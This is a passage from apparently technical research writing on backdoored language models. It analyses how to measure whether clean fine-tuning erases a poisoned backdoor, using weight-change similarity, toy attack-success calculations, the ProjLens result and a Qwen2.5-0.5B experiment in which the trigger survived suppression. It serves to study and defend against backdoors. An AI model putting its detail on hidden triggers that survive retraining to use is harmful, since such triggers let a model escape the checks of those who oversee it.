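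This result matters for calculating c, because ΔB can consist mostly of ordinary learning. Suppose ΔB = (4, 1), where the 4 comes from ordinary learning and the 1 from the backdoor. If ΔC = (−4, 0), then c = 16/17, or 94%, even though the backdoor is untouched. If ΔC = (0, −1), then c is only 6%, although the backdoor is gone. A better definition of ΔB is the backdoored weights minus those of a twin model trained on clean data, which is how *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines the change due to a backdoor.

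The experimenter should also calculate c for the same clean fine-tuning of a never-backdoored model. Two random changes to 4 billion weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.00002, so even a small c can be far from chance. But if the control's c is just as large, the overlap does not come from repairing the backdoor.

### Why a remaining weight change may not work

A backdoor depends on several parts working together, so most of ΔB can remain after the backdoor stops working. Suppose the detector in the toy model also has a strength d, so that L = 10·a·d − 4 on triggered prompts. Poisoned training raises both a and d from 0 to 1. If clean fine-tuning returns a to 0 and leaves d at 1, c is 50% and the ASR is 1.8%, the same as without the trigger. If it halves both, c is again 50%, but L = 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and the ASR is 18%.

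Part of a weight change can be useless on its own but essential in combination with other parts. *ProjLens* (2026) shows this in the component that connects an image encoder to a language model. Keeping only the strongest direction of the backdoor's weight change in each of the component's two layers gave an ASR of 0%, while keeping three directions gave 75.4%.

A backdoor can stop working with c at exactly zero, as in one of Khilar's models. Khilar kept the first six layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B fixed during the poisoned training, then trained only those layers on clean data. Since ΔB and ΔC involve different weights, their product is zero. The clean training stopped the backdoor completely, but the trigger was still the top candidate recovered from the weights.

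By the definition of erasure used so far, clean training had only suppressed this backdoor, though Khilar describes it as destroyed. Every weight that the poisoned training had changed was still the same, and restoring the first six layers to their values before clean training would bring back the backdoored model exactly. This result was an accident in one small model, and the same procedure left the backdoor working in all 20 GPT-2 models. The procedure also prevented clean training from changing the poisoned weights, which ordinary fine-tuning would not do.
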